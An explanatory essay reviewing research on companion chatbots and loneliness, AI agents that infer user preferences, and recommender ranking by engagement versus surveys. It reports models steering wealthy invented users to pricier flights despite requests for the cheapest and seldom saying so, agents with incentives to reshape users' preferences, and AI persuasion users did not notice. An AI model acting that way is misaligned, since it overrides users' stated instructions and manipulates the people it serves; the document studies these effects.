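Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least briefly. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, a Harvard University podcast, De Freitas describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before. This happened consistently over a week of use, and the loneliest people benefited most. But they did not start the next day any less lonely.

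Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in the podcast that this pattern suggests an addictive technology. A person wakes up lonely, gets relief from the chatbot and needs it again the next day. He may be right, but a need that returns every day isn't necessarily a sign of addiction, since hunger also returns the day after a meal. The case for addiction would be stronger if people grew lonelier between chats or needed longer ones to get the same relief.

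The benefit also depends on the alternative. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article published by an app maker, reports that short sessions with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 new university students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became measurably less lonely.

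The two results are compatible if a chat lifts people's mood for an hour but doesn't give them more human company. The students' experiment also counts against the claim that companion chatbots quickly make people lonelier, since the chatbot group did no worse than the journal group. But two weeks is too short to rule out later harm, and students surrounded by possible friends may fare differently from a widower living alone.

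Durham University Business School's press release *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* summarises five studies with 1,447 participants. People who saw their companion as attentive and non-judgmental felt more accepted and less lonely. The release presents this as an effect of the companion, but the results it describes are associations. People who already feel comforted may be more inclined to call a chatbot attentive.

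### Separating the cause from the choice

Two equations show why surveys have trouble settling the question. Let L be a person's loneliness this month and U the time she spends with a companion:

next month's loneliness = aL + bU + other causes

next month's use = cL + dU + other causes

Heavy chatbot users could be lonelier on average because chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people choose chatbots, or because something else, such as a divorce, affects both loneliness and use.

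To estimate b, researchers have to change people's use at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they could use AI again. They also saw more people. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot.

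This is better evidence of cause than a correlation with heavy use, although participants knew what they were giving up, which could have affected their answers. But 84.4% said productivity was their most frequent use, so this isn't a test of companionship. Someone who gives up a chatbot she uses for spreadsheets may ask a colleague for help and gain some human contact, while someone who gives up a companion may lose her only conversation of the evening.

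Researchers studying companion chatbots should therefore recruit lonely people who don't yet use one and randomly give half of them access for a year. They would also need to assign some people in each half a human partner to text, as Li's team did. If chatbot use falls among those with a human partner, that would suggest loneliness had been driving it. Comparing the two groups without a partner would show the effect of the chatbot by itself. Researchers should ask about loneliness at set times, not just after a chat, and follow everyone, including those who delete the app.

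Taking companions away from people who already have them is a different test. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role play from its app. If users were lonely in the month after such a loss, that wouldn't show the companion had been good for them, because some of their distress could come from losing it.

A company could test whether prolonging conversations reduces users' loneliness without taking anyone's companion away. It could give half of its new users a chatbot that never tries to keep them talking after they say goodbye, give the other half the usual version, and ask both groups about loneliness and time with friends six months later. If the first group used the chatbot less and was no lonelier, the company would have evidence that the extra time hadn't been reducing loneliness.

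## Agents that learn a user's preferences from past choices

An AI agent that buys or books things for a user does much of its work out of her sight, whereas someone talking to a companion chatbot sees every reply and can stop answering. The agent often relies on records the user made for other purposes, such as receipts and emails.

### From screenshots to a profile

Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a program that infers facts about a person from what appears on their screen. A language model that can read images turns screenshots into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation appears, the statement that the user has been invited gets a 1, while the statement that they need a suit is a guess and might get 0.4. Each statement also has a rate of decay, because someone remains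 a PhD student for years but fixes a software bug in a day. The program revises old statements as new screenshots arrive, and an assistant uses them to look for tasks it could do for the user. After seeing such an invitation, it found Shaikh a place to rent a suit within his budget.

In *ProAgentBench* (2026), one model decides when the user needs help and another decides what help to give. The agent in *Deep Personalization* (2026) receives a record of how the user reacted to its recent suggestions, including whether she accepted, dismissed or ignored them.

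Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to check statements that the program had derived from their emails. The participants judged about 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those to which the program had assigned the highest confidence. Five people then used the assistant for five days, and two asked to keep it. These tests are small, and many of the statements concern facts rather than preferences. The program can infer from an invitation that a man is going to a wedding, but the invitation is little evidence of whether he would rather rent a suit or wear his old one.

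A wrong guess about a preference is also harder to correct when an agent acts on it. A viewer who dislikes the first film in a list can pick the fourth, and the company records her choice. If an agent books an Italian restaurant for her, she may never learn that the Ethiopian one next door had a table. If she doesn't complain, the agent counts the booking as a success. Xu and colleagues describe personalisation as a closed loop in which the outcomes of an agent's actions refine its model of the user, but this loop can correct only the mistakes someone notices. Shaikh's program does let users read, edit and delete its statements, which helps users who check them.

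### Should people describe their tastes or show them?

A user could avoid much of this guesswork by telling the agent what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether that works better than letting the agent see her past choices.

The study's 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy only the participant's instructions, then counted how often each copy correctly predicted the new choices. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus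 could depend on what either agent chose.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Instructions she wrote | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The agent scored 65% with no information about the person. Her instructions raised that by six points and her choices by nine. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is less than half a choice out of 13, but it is half the size of the gain from instructions.

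Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they came from hard questions, in which the lotteries were worth similar amounts on average. Choices on easy questions were less informative because one lottery was clearly better and nearly everyone made the same choice.

So did two questions designed to detect departures from the standard economic theory of risk. An example with invented prizes might offer a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, then a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in each. But many people take the certain $30 in the first and try for $40 in the second. Participants who showed more patterns of this kind were harder to predict, especially from their instructions, perhaps because such tastes are hard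 to put into words. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

People wrote short instructions, averaging 239 characters, and often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, included more about expected value, and worked about as well as the choices themselves. However, Claude wrote them after seeing the person's 13 choices, so they summarised that person's behaviour. The improvement shows that written instructions can contain the information in the choices, but not that people could write such instructions with better coaching. Instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own.

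Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants had to pick one source for the agent to use, those for whom it made a difference picked the better one 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

### What a match leaves out

The experiment by Ellis and Huang makes a strong case for learning from behaviour. Participants had money at stake, the researchers tested the agents on new choices, and the main results held when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. But an agent succeeded if it chose what the participant chose, whether or not the choice was good for her. If she carelessly picked a lottery that was worse in every respect, an agent scored a match by picking it too.

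The tasks did not involve temptation, since both lotteries in a pair offered money and neither offered an immediate pleasure that would do harm later. Apart from ordinary mistakes, participants had little reason to choose differently from what they would have wanted on reflection. Ellis and Huang say that stated and revealed preferences may diverge when people give too much weight to the present, and they leave this for future research. If the choices had been between sleep and another episode at midnight, the agent with the viewing history might have predicted them even more accurately while serving the person worse.

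The new lotteries were also designed to resemble the old ones, so the result applies best to an agent choosing, say, travel insurance for someone whose circumstances haven't changed. It is less relevant to an agent choosing for a traveller who used to fly alone and now has a baby.

### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

Most requests to an AI system can go well or badly in many more ways than a lottery, which varies only in its prizes and probabilities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences for chatbots' answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants said how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them, then had about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant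 rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings.

The analysis used one feature of the text to represent each of seven qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. If stated priorities guided ratings, people who cared more about safety should have given more credit for such phrases. When a person ranked a quality one standard deviation higher among her priorities, the credit she gave for its feature rose by an average of 0.09 points across the seven qualities, which is indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual for its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, although the survey hadn't mentioned length.

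Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived each model's answers. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. This suggests that their stated priorities did reflect what they valued, and counting cautionary phrases was probably a poor way to measure safety. People's choices can therefore seem to contradict their stated priorities when the proxy for those priorities is poor.

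Concrete requests were more useful than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length. For an agent, "no flights before eight" is likely to be a better guide than "comfort matters to me".

Knowing a person's past behaviour did little to help predict which answers they would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding information about the individual, such as their earlier ratings or priorities, raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points. By contrast, two lottery choices were enough for a clear gain.

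The difference probably arises because the lottery choices all depended on a person's attitude to risk, which can be estimated from a few choices. Six conversations contain little evidence about each of the many things a person might like in an answer. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, but when they estimated a person's tastes from each half of their conversations, the two estimates hardly correlated (0.02 on average). An agent with years of someone's email has more evidence, but it also has to make many more kinds of decision. Like other chatbot ratings, those in PRISM don't measure whether an answer helped.

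### How accurate guesses can narrow a person's choices

An agent can predict each choice well and still get the overall pattern wrong. Suppose a man picks dramas 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, in no particular order. An agent that always picks a drama will match him 60% of the time, while one that picks at random in his proportions will match him only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Developers who judge agents by match rate will prefer the first, even though it never picks the comedies and documentaries that make up 40% of his choices.

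Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, looked for this kind of narrowing among 1,000 Facebook users. They repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received the user's age, gender, ten other followed pages and a profile based on status updates. Compared with picking one page from each pair at random, both agents favoured popular pages, the generic one more strongly (0.21 SD, against 0.08 for the personalised one). But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more (0.31 SD, against 0.21 for the generic one).

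The second experiment by Matz and colleagues is more informative because it compares agents' picks with people's own choices instead of random ones. They asked 348 people to pick at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from catalogues of 150 each, and had agents pick the same number for them. This time the personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Its picks were less mainstream than the person's own (by 0.74 SD) and just as spread out across genres, though slightly more alike in content (0.18 SD). The generic agent's picks were much more mainstream than people's own but slightly more varied. How an agent narrows people's choices therefore depends on the information it has, and agents don't simply make everyone's taste the same.

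The losses were larger when an agent chose one item at a time, and when it worked from a person's past choices of the same kind of item. An agent that books a restaurant each Friday based on the person's earlier bookings would do both.

Some of the human participants saw catalogues that ChatGPT had sorted for them, but the sorting made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their picks were, perhaps because they could still browse all 150 items. Someone who leaves the choice to an agent doesn't get that chance to browse. But the researchers didn't test whether people would have enjoyed the agents' picks less than their own, and a narrow list may suit someone who reads only thrillers.

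### Guessing what the user can afford

An agent that reads someone's email can also infer things that person never meant to tell it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models with 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Every user had the same 200 flight options, priced between $91 and $883.

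Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users for identical requests, in every category with usable results. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Recommending more expensive options may be good service when the user hasn't mentioned price, since wealthier people may prefer a direct flight and a wider seat. But the users were invented, so the experiment couldn't measure whether these options were better for them.

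Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest one. Given that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed anything other than price. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" in light of what they think the user can afford, and a dollar limit leaves less room for interpretation.

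Blocking the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, but blocking the employment part raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. When the agents had no profile and could read only the inbox, the average gap for flights was still about a third as large as with the profile.

The lottery participants often wrote vague instructions, and their past choices filled in what was missing. An instruction like "the cheapest flight" is clear, so an agent has no good reason to replace it with a guess about the user's wealth. Models apparently differ in how they handle conflicts between instructions and past choices. When Ellis and Huang gave models both, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

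### An agent that books someone's evenings

Suppose an agent plans Ruth's evenings. She can go to a class or have dinner with friends, or she can watch films at home until after midnight. Given both options at six o'clock, she would choose the films 40% of the time. But the agent learns from her streaming history after a bad winter, when she stayed up late on 60 nights out of 100, often because the next episode started automatically. It infers that she likes late nights at home, so it lines up a film and arranges nothing with her friends. She watches it 90% of the time because she has no other plans.

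After 50 evenings, her record shows 105 late nights out of 150, or 70%. The agent's guess that she will stay up late is now right 90% of the time, up from 60% in the original record. If the agent had started from a record with 40 late nights out of 100, it would have booked early evenings. She would have gone along with those 90% of the time too, and her record would show 45 late nights out of 150, or 30%. The two starting records lead the agent to opposite conclusions about the same woman, and each conclusion looks 90% accurate.

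*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about feeds and chatbots, where a repeated choice may reflect earlier exposure, an existing preference, or both. Ruth's tastes have stayed the same so far. But if her friends stop calling and she comes to prefer films, the agent will have changed the preference it was supposed to learn.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may have an incentive to do this even if nobody intends it. Suppose Ruth initially values an early evening at 2 and a late one at 1. After ten late evenings in a row, she values an early evening at 1 and a late one at 3. The table adds up the values over 30 evenings.

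| Plan | By her taste on each evening | By her original taste | By her later taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| All late | 70 | 30 | 90 |

An agent that maximises her satisfaction as she feels it at the time will choose late evenings, although by her original taste they are half as good. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly use a measure like the one in the first column of figures. The incentive depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Over fewer than 20 evenings, the early plan scores higher because there are too few evenings to benefit enough from the change in her taste.

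If the agent judges everything by Ruth's original taste, it has no reason to change that taste, but it also preserves whatever she happened to want when it arrived. If it arrived at the end of the bad winter, she may be stuck with late nights. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encourages influence that people may object to or is so cautious that the agent often shouldn't act. You also can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are bad. The table would be the same if the late films were choir rehearsals that Ruth dreaded for ten weeks and then loved, but most people would be glad the agent had booked those.

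Nobody knows how often real agents change people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes responded to what they saw. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement pushed their tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next click did so less. Engagement figures can't reveal this problem because they look equally good whether a system satisfies a taste or replaces it. The researchers propose estimating how tastes would have developed with random recommendations and penalising a recommender for moving them away from that estimate. This worked in the simulation, but it would also penalise a system that introduced someone to music she came to love.

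Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal the influence either. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that fitted its arguments to each participant's circumstances moved participants' rankings closer to the ranking the researchers had assigned to the AI. The researchers detected no change in how participants rated the AI. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for influence that moves users' wishes towards a system's own ends. If a streaming company supplied Ruth's agent, her growing taste for films would benefit the company, and she might sincerely say she was happy with the agent.

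In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, and they distinguish passing wants from goals, identity and values. On this view, it would matter little if Ruth's agent changed which films she felt like watching, but a lot if she stopped thinking of herself as someone who makes time for friends. Their argument is theoretical, though they cite research in which people came to value things more after choosing them, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. It is unclear whether the same happens when an agent chooses for them.

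Ruth's agent could easily check its guess. On one evening in ten, it could offer her both options at six o'clock and record that she had a real choice. Over 100 evenings, she would choose a late night on about four of the ten test evenings, compared with 81 of the 90 that the agent planned. That difference should make its developers doubt the 90% accuracy.

The time of the offer would affect the result, though. At eleven, with a film already playing, Ruth might choose to stay up far more often, and her behaviour alone can't establish which choice reflects what she really wants. She could decide in advance by telling the agent to book early evenings and ignore her if she tries to cancel. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. But if Ruth's sister turns up unexpectedly,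 Ruth will have a good reason to cancel that the agent doesn't know about. A deadline might help, as it did with the app limits that people could change only from the next day. Ruth could cancel freely until five, when she isn't yet tired and the first episode hasn't started.

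## Ranking by what people say they want

Ruth can tell her agent at five o'clock how she would like to spend the evening. A platform with a billion users can't have that conversation with each of them, so it needs an easier way to learn what they want. YouTube and Facebook have both changed the main quantity they optimize their rankings for, and the results show how much the choice of new quantity matters.

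### YouTube and Facebook change their proxies

Viewers click on a video before watching it, so ranking by clicks rewards a misleading thumbnail as much as a good video. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention rose in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects this and similar evidence from company statements and leaked documents. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute.

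Ranking by watch time discourages misleading thumbnails, because disappointed viewers soon leave. But it also rewards anything that keeps them watching longer, such as the long teasing openings in the Goodhart example. YouTube later added surveys that ask some viewers what they thought of a video. It trained a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say, and uses those predictions in its ranking alongside engagement.

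YouTube also lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company that had stopped the test after three weeks would probably have kept promoting the tabloid videos.

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", on the theory that people gain more from exchanges with others than from passive scrolling. The new ranking favoured posts that people were likely to comment on and discuss. In a test that year, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. According to the workshop's participants, ranking changes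 usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which fits the small effects in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

Facebook's 2018 change only swapped one kind of engagement for another, because comments are engagement too. Leaked analyses from the company showed that political and health posts with high engagement tended to be of low quality. In 2021, Facebook stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments or shares. The company had evidently stopped treating a comment about politics as a sign of value, though the analyses don't prove that the 2018 change made political posts worse. Survey answers worked better for political posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked these posts partly by whether people were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

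More recent descriptions of ranking mention several kinds of signal. In 2022, Facebook began asking people whether they wanted more or fewer posts like one they had just seen. In 2023, Instagram listed surveys as one of four classes of ranking signal. Pinterest, in an overview quoted by Social Media Today, calls engagement a critical signal but warns that optimising only for it can bring up clickbait or harmful posts.

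Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used models that predict survey answers, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Both can be right, since companies that send people to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably more interested in such alternatives than most. Platforms also keep much of this practice private, so outsiders can't tell how much weight survey answers carry in a ranking.

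### Personal finance or a paternity scandal

A live platform changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell whether people are better off with the content they say they would ideally want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built their own recommender to test this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023).

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they "IDEALLY" would want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then set ten articles aside and, for each one, trained one model to predict a person's actual preference and another to predict their ideal preference. The models used only that person's read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42 articles.

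In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave those two answers for the 42 articles. The system then recommended one of the remaining ten to each participant. Random assignment determined whether this was the article the models predicted she would most actually want, the one they predicted she would most ideally want, or one picked at random. Participants rated the recommendation, then chose between reading that article and one drawn at random from the ten. They all then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings did not come only from people who had been keen to read it.

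Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models ranked different articles first. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
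| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend one about a salacious paternity scandal. People enjoyed the actual-preference model's kind of article more but felt better off after the ideal-preference model's kind. The actual-preference model got more clicks but did worse on most of the other ratings.

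The 40% figure also means that most people who got an ideal-preference recommendation would rather have had a random article. A feed of such recommendations might do little good because people would scroll past them.

People who would ideally read about pensions may also like to think that doing so benefited them. If so, the same flattering self-image produces both the ideal preference and the rating of 3.91. Nobody checked whether participants' savings improved. But participants admitted that they enjoyed the articles they would ideally read less, so they weren't inflating their answers to every question.

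The "actual" preferences also came from a questionnaire, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference rather than stated preferences with behaviour. The actual-preference model also wasn't very good at finding tempting articles. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the people who had supplied the training data, its picks scored 57 for how much people actually wanted to read them, against 52 for the ideal-preference model's picks. On the ideal scale, its picks scored 50 and the ideal-preference model's scored 65. The ideal-preference model therefore gave people much more of what they ideally wanted to read and only a little less of what they actually wanted to read. A company with years of click data could probably find more tempting articles, and it would then lose more clicks by switching to ideal preferences.

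Each person read only one article, and someone who welcomes one piece of advice about pensions may not welcome the thirtieth in an evening. The researchers also picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed a lot, so the conflict is probably milder in an ordinary feed. The experiment is good evidence that people can tell the two kinds of preference apart and that a model can learn both, but weak evidence about what would happen to someone who used a feed built on such a model for a year.

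### Would it cost the company money?

Khambatta and colleagues expect companies to resist the change because they profit from engagement. In the experiment, the share of people who chose the recommended article was 23% lower with ideal-preference recommendations. People said they would pay 35 cents a month more for these recommendations, though nobody actually paid. If advertising revenue fell in proportion to clicks, the higher fee would make up the loss only for a company that earned less than about $1.50 a month per user from advertising.

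Advertising revenue also depends on whether people still use the platform next year. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement to get it. Facebook once stopped using several quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature based on an experiment lasting one or two weeks, which would have shown only the gain.

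It is less certain whether surveys help retention. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. This wasn't true of every survey, and the result depended on the wording and on how the platforms defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that using surveys in ranking can help, but they know of no clear public evidence. The platforms' evidence is also only a correlation, like the link between hearts and staying active on Meta's chatbot.

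This is a case for adding surveys to a ranking that also predicts clicks and comments, not for dropping engagement altogether. Some platforms at the workshop had kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and found that those users spent substantially less time on the site and were less likely to keep using it.

### Guessing answers that nobody gave

A survey reaches only a small fraction of users and posts. To rank everything else, a company predicts the missing answers as it predicts likes, with a model that uses features of the post, the user and the user's past behaviour. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between these predictions and people's real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

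Such a model can still be useful to a feed that chooses from many posts. Suppose predictions and answers both follow bell curves, and the feed picks the post with the best prediction out of 100, which will be about 2.5 SD above average. With a correlation of 0.2, people's answers about that post would average 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 SD, above the mean. Any single prediction may be badly wrong, but users would rate the top of the feed noticeably higher than randomly chosen posts. Several platforms warned that the same model can work well for posts about cats and poorly for posts about politics, so a company may have to survey more people about the subjects where the model fails.

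The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants had often seen answers differ significantly depending on whether people were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make people angry in general. Some had also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This explains why one YouTube survey offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

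Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can exploit this sensitivity by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If that is true, the company had already decided what users' answers should mean. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that teams of people inside companies choose a recommender's objectives.

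Users can also manipulate a ranking. Some Twitter users have reported or dismissed tweets to benefit themselves or a cause. Surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons because the platform chooses respondents at random, so an organised group can't volunteer its opinions. But predicting survey answers may make manipulation easier again. If a model learns that posts with many likes usually get good answers, a creator can buy likes to raise a post's predicted answers without improving the post.

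### A rarely used button as an anchor

Some buttons give clearer evidence than others of what people value. Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and hardly anyone would press it for a tweet they valued. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used this button as an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning the designer assumes in advance. They then inferred what more common behaviours, such as clicks and replies, indicate about value.

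To illustrate the method, suppose Twitter's algorithm sends 1,000 notifications and users click on 200 of them. We assume that users value 500 of the 1,000.

1. Twitter also sends some notifications at random, and users click on 10% of those. Assume that nobody values the random ones. Then 10% is the click rate for unvalued notifications, and 50 of the 200 clicks were on notifications that users didn't value. The other 150 were on valued ones, so a click means a 75% chance of value.
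2. Users press "See less often" on ten of the 200 notifications they clicked. By assumption, they press it only when they don't value a notification, so they pressed it on ten of the 50 unvalued ones, a rate of 20%.
3. Users reply to 40 of the 200 tweets, and press "See less often" on one of those 40. If one press stands for five unvalued notifications, then 35 of the 40 replies, or 88%, went to tweets that users valued.

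The third step works only if users press the button at the same rate on unvalued tweets with replies as on other unvalued tweets they clicked. It also requires the 20% rate for clicked notifications, not the rate for all unvalued notifications. Suppose users press the button on only nine of the 450 unvalued notifications they didn't click. The rate for all unvalued notifications is then 19 in 500, or 3.8%. If we used that rate for the clicked notifications, ten presses would imply 263 unvalued notifications among the 200 clicked, which is impossible.

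Milli and colleagues had similar trouble with real data. Their simplest model produced mostly negative probabilities, and in another, most kinds of engagement counted as evidence against value. The results became sensible once they accounted for people often opening a notification to find out whether they want it. They fitted the final model to three days of Twitter notifications.

| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the tweet |
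|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The model also learned from combinations of behaviour. If someone opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the estimated chance of value was 91%. If she was already using the app when she clicked and then stayed a long time, the estimate was only 64%, presumably because she might have stayed anyway. An ordinary weighted sum would count a long visit equally in both cases.

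These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers, too, assumed that nobody valued the random notifications and that users valued half of those the algorithm chose. In the example, every extra click the algorithm wins therefore counts as a click on something valued. An algorithm trained to get clicks might have won them with teasing headlines, and the method would still count those clicks as valued. Milli and colleagues warn about this and call this step of their method a heuristic.

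The anchor also misses tweets that people dislike but don't reject. People who are quarreling, for example, rarely ask to see less of the quarrel. The researchers note that users may reply because they are angry, yet their model estimates a 93% chance that a user values a tweet they reply to. They judged the model by whether its results looked reasonable, and suggest comparing it with surveys as a further check. Such a check could well have changed the figure for replies, since readers in the later Twitter audit said they wanted fewer of the political tweets that the engagement ranking had picked.

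### Who comes back next month?

Return visits require neither a survey nor a special button. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two-self model by Kleinberg and colleagues. They assume that both the impulsive and the forward-looking self can bring a user back to a platform, but that impulse fades quickly while the pull of a worthwhile visit lasts. Her rate of visits at time t is:

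λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over her past visits, each at a time t′, and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. Each past visit triggers an average of a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ because it was useful to her. β₁ and β₂ set how fast these two effects fade, and β₁ is larger, so the impulse effect fades faster.

Suppose an evening of gossip and an evening of cookery lessons each trigger half an extra visit on average. The pull of the gossip halves every six hours, and the pull of the lessons halves every ten days. After one day, about 94% of the gossip's extra visits have happened, compared with 7% of those from the lessons. The two evenings lead to the same number of visits, but a company can tell them apart by when people return. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a company with enough data of this kind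 can separate the two effects.

They tested the method only on simulated users, and they leave out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. That omission is serious for social media. The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that habits of use also fade slowly, so the method would probably mistake part of such a habit for usefulness. It is better suited to a site that people visit for many reasons than to one they open every time they pick up their phone.

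These methods can estimate the value only of items that people have seen. A company that always shows the most popular items will never learn that some users would love an obscure one. Showing several items at once reduces the engagement lost by testing an obscure one. If a user has a 30% chance of clicking on each of five popular videos, independently of the others, there is an 83% chance that she clicks on at least one. Replacing one of them with a niche video that she has a 10% chance of clicking lowers this to 78%, and the company may discover something that she comes back for.

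### Telling the feed what to show

All the methods so far leave the user waiting for a company to work out what she wants. She could instead write it down. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a written request to the ordinary ranking formula:

score = usual score + w × v

Here v is how satisfied the user would be with an item given her request, and w is how much the request counts. The request can be loose, such as films with the mood of *Her* but without AI, or it can be a standing rule, such as never recommending war films. The usual score still matters because users don't write down everything they like.

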